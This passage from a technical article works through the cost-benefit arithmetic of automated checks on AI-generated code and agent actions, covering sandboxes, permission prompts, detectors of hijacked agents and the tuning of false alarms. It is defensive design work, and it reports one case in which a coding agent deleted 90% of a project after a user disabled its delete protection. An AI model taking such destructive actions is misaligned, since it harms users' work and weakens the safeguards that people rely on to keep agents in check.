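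It may still be worth having. Let π be the share of programs that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the false rejection rate. Let *H* be the average cost when a harmful program runs, and *R* the average cost of a false rejection. Per program, the check saves π*cH* and costs (1 − π)*fR*, so it pays for itself if

*H* ÷ *R* > (1 − π)*f* ÷ (π*c*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.999 × 0.018 ÷ 0.001, or about 18, so preventing one harm has to matter more than avoiding about 18 false rejections. Saving the only copy of a log probably matters that much, but preventing a stray temporary file doesn't.

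A developer can measure *f* but usually has to guess π, and the guess matters a lot. The table gives the break-even number of false rejections per harm for a check that catches everything.

| Harmful programs per 10,000 | *f* = 0.4% | *f* = 1.8% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 10 |

Harm is common in some settings. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that about 20% of the agent skills in one public registry were malicious. At that share, a check with a 1.8% false rejection rate is worth having even if a harm is only a tenth as bad as a false rejection.

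Published tests tend to resemble the registry more than ordinary traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of tools that look for signs of an attack in an agent's records. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector trained for the paper would raise 12 false alerts for each true one if 2% of sessions were under attack, and about 250 if the rate were 0.1%, as in the example above.

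The same rule can compare two settings of one check if it is applied to the differences between them. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's classifier imply that if 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the quick stage alone would catch about one more of them than both stages together, but would wrongly block about 810 more harmless actions. Using the quick stage alone would therefore make sense only if preventing one more harm were worth at least about 780 false denials. Dividing all of the quick stage's false denials by all of its catches would make it seem to break even at only 91.

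### Confinement and retries change the sum

Confinement lowers *H* by limiting the damage a harmful program can do. *R* is lower when the model can retry, because it often generates an acceptable replacement within a minute of a rejection.

Suppose the damage from a harmful program takes a working day, or 480 minutes, to repair, and an analyst takes 10 minutes to write a falsely rejected script by hand. A retry takes about a minute, roughly the median time Luo and colleagues report for a Sieve query. If retrying rescues 60% of rejected programs, as in the earlier worked example, a false rejection takes 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 minutes to resolve on average. If a sandbox prevents 95% of the damage, the average repair time for a harmful program falls to 24 minutes.

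| | No retry (*R* = 10 minutes) | One retry (*R* = 5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **No sandbox (*H* = 480 minutes)** | 48 | 96 |
| **Sandbox (*H* = 24 minutes)** | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Each number is how many false rejections are as bad as one harm, and the check in the example is worth having only if that number exceeds 18. Without a sandbox, the check is clearly worth having. With a sandbox, its false rejections outweigh the harm it prevents, even with a retry, so the operator could drop the check or loosen it. If a looser version still caught all the harmful programs, it would break even at a false rejection rate of about 0.5%.

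The 95% is plausible for an empty scratch folder but not for an agent that edits a real project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 42% of the cases where an agent had done damage or someone had demonstrated an attack, the harm reached beyond the project folder. A sandbox around the project could have prevented at most those cases. People are more likely to report dramatic losses, so the true share could be quite different.

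For the project's own files, being able to undo changes lowers *H* more. In the cases where recovery was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and holds the changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

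### People loosen checks that interrupt them

The break-even rule assumes that the check stays on, but a check that interrupts people too often gives them a reason to weaken it or turn it off.

The largest set of figures comes from data on Claude Code's permission prompts that Anthropic published in August 2026. Users approve 97% of these prompts, but they rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do refuse some requests. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, but far more allow everything that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off entirely.

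These figures concern prompts to people, not automatic rejections. A user can approve a prompt with one keystroke, but has to change an automatic check's settings to get past it. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, its replacement for the prompts. And some of the rules may be sensible, since a user working in a disposable container has little to lose by allowing Python.

The pattern does appear elsewhere. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) looked more closely at requests that seemed risky or unexpected.

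Zhong and colleagues provide evidence from cases closer to automatic rejection. In 41 of their reports, a sandbox was too strict for the work, too loose to prevent the harm, or both. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and repeated offers to rerun commands without protection led users to disable the protection. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

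A strict check can catch fewer harmful programs than a looser one if its false rejections lead the operator to turn it off. Suppose each false rejection has a 1 in 200 chance of making the operator turn the check off for good. This number is invented, since nobody seems to have measured it. The strict check above makes 180 false rejections per 10,000 programs, so it has only a 41% chance of still being on after all 10,000. If the 10 harmful programs are spread evenly among them, it catches an average of 6.6. A looser check that catches only 80% of harmful programs while it is on, but makes 40 false rejections, tends to stay on longer and catches an average of 7.3.

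Operators will sometimes need exceptions, so it helps to make narrow ones easy to grant. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants could limit a permission to a boundary such as one folder. They chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, but each grant covered much less. For an automatic check, the equivalent is a setting such as Claude Code's `allowWrite`, which allows writes to one more folder.

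### Measuring on difficult harmless programs

Tuning starts with the measurement described earlier, on harmless programs that the developer didn't use to write the rules. The set should include some programs that look like attacks, such as one that searches a log for the word `sudo`, because a check can flag these much more often than ordinary programs. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the detector described above flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

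New tools can also change the rate, as a new model did for Sieve. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that the same detector had seen in training, its false alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. A second detector's rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and neither detector's threshold had changed.

### Reject some things and flag others

When a pattern is doubtful, the check can at first let the program run and record the match. The developer can read a sample of matches before deciding whether to block them.

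In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), language models did weight-space programming, which means they wrote code that sets the weights of small neural networks. The networks then played simple games. Before the code runs, a static check rejects imports outside an allowlist, calls such as `open` and `eval`, and the functions that the numerical library NumPy uses to read and write files. The check flags but does not reject `while` loops, routines that solve linear equations, and code with more than 1,000 hard-coded numbers.

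The flagged constructs are a greater risk to the experiment than to the computer. The models had to design the weights, not fit them, and a solver or an open-ended loop might mean that the code was fitting them. Lehmann could check for this after the run, and the code ran in an isolated process with a time limit, so there was little reason to block these constructs beforehand.

The check flagged 210 of 3,719 networks, 193 of them for a `while` loop. Lehmann excluded none, and calculated that excluding all 210 would have changed no result by more than 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ban like DrugClaw's on `while` loops would have discarded about 5% of the networks for almost no benefit.

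Another flag marked signs of forbidden search in Python programs that played the games. It matched 56 of 138 programs, partly because the instructions allowed some of the same techniques for other purposes. Among the strongest models' programs, flagged ones scored no higher than the rest (0.38 against 0.44). Lehmann would have lost 41% of the programs by rejecting every flagged one, with no sign that they had gained anything by searching.

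Flagging works for code whose effects someone can assess or undo later. Deleting a file outside a sandbox isn't such an effect, so a check should reject code that does it.

A check can also have responses between allowing and blocking. SkillGate logs every decision and blocks a skill file, quarantines it for a person to review, installs it with a warning, or allows it, depending on a model's verdict and confidence. In a test, it wrongly flagged 1.13% of about 1,500 harmless files, compared with 17.4% and 50.4% for two existing tools. However, it missed 23% of the malicious files.

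Someone has to read the flags, however, and at Lehmann's rate, 10,000 programs would produce more than 560 flags. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing a detector's threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Precision in its test was at least 97%, but 87% of the runs were failures. The paper warns that at realistic failure rates, most flags would be false alarms.

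### Narrow the rule that causes the most trouble

One rule often causes most of the false rejections. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that screens agents' actions. At its strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A single classifier caused 14 of those errors because it was trained on the text of prompt injections but used to judge file writes and emails. The default setting sends such actions to an evaluator that considers the context. It blocked none of the 50, though the true false rejection rate could still be as high as 7%.

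*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) applied this kind of narrowing on a larger scale to CodeQL, a static analyzer that searches code for security flaws using queries that developers can edit. The researchers ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects, read 50 false alarms from each of the ten queries that produced the most, and added an exception to the queries for each recurring cause.

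The exceptions removed 409 of the 500 false alarms they had read (82%), but only 3,158 of the 20,000 in the full set (16%).

Some exceptions carried over much better than others:

| Exception | False alarms removed, reviewed sample | False alarms removed, full set |
|---|---|---|
| The code always releases the lock it takes | 20 of 25 (80%) | 188 of 383 (49%) |
| User input only chooses which part of the program runs | 32 of 50 (64%) | 347 of 643 (54%) |
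| Only an authorized user can reach the code | 111 of 126 (88%) | 526 of 19,154 (3%) |

The lock exception matches a structure that any Java program might contain. The exception for authorized users relies largely on a list of methods the researchers had reviewed, so it rarely matches code in other projects. An exception for generated code will probably stay useful longer if it describes a structure, such as `to_csv` called with no file name, than if it lists particular programs.

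Coding agents can write some of the exceptions that remove false alarms. Sajadi and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code 50 new false alarms each. With one of the researchers' exceptions as a template, Codex wrote a query that removed the false alarm in 28 cases, and Claude Code did so in 31. Without a template, each agent succeeded in 14 cases.

### Retest on harmful samples

Each exception can also let something harmful through. The CodeQL exceptions removed seven of the 56 correct findings, some because of an exception for test and example code. All 56 came from two of the ten queries, so the study can't show how many correct findings the exceptions would remove for the other eight.

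Ordinary traffic contains too few harmful programs to reveal such losses, so the developer needs to test the check against a separate set of harmful samples after every change.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) shows what can happen if a developer counts only false alarms. It compares three ways of filtering warnings about possible bugs, using 160 false alarms and 40 real bugs. One of them, EVIDENT, has a language model build a small test for each warning, while the other two let the model make the final decision.

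| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| BugLens | 127 of 160 | 14 of 40 |
| Codex | 124 of 160 | 18 of 40 |

EVIDENT ranks last on false alarms alone. If the same proportions held for the check that made 180 false rejections, EVIDENT would reduce them to about 65 and still catch all 10 harmful programs, which lowers the break-even point from 18 false rejections per harmful program caught to 6.5. BugLens would reduce them to about 37 but let through three or four of the 10. BugLens is the better choice only if a harmful program does less damage than about eight false rejections. EVIDENT missed no bugs, but it was tested on 40, so its true loss rate could be as high as 9%.
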